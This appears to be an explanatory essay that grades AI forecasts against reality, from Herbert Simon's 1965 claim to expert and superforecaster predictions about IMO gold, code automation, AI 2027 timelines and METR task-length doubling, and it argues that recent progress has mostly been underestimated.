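Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 also failed, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026, this anonymous site had settled five well-known predictions and counted only one as correct, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site selects the most publicized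 predictions, so its results don't show how accurate forecasters are in general.

More recently, professional forecasters have predicted dates that were too late. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

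In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds the same pattern. He reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as six to 18 months. That roughly fits one of the ledger's misses, Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, since Anthropic reported over 80% for its own code in May 2026. However, 18 months of fast progress would favour anyone who tends to predict fast progress, so company leaders may not do as well over a longer period.

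The *AI 2027* scenario makes enough numerical predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's step from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. In November, the same group calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be true, because the first covers a range of predictions and the second only the speed-up from AI, but the group was grading its own work both times.

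The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's latest panel may also be too late. Its median expert gives an even chance that by 2030, an AI will complete software tasks that take people eight hours with 80% success. The median superforecaster expects this by 2028 and the public by 2037. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 70-minute tasks at that success rate, so task length would have to double about 2.8 times to reach eight hours. That would take 11 months at Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, or about 20 months at the seven-month average since 2019. At either rate, a model would reach eight hours in 2027 unless progress slows, though METR would need more long tasks to measure this well.

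Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, and skill at forecasting benchmark results may not help much. A forecaster who underestimates how quickly AI will pass tests can still overestimate how soon it will do a whole job. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work includes much more than reading images.
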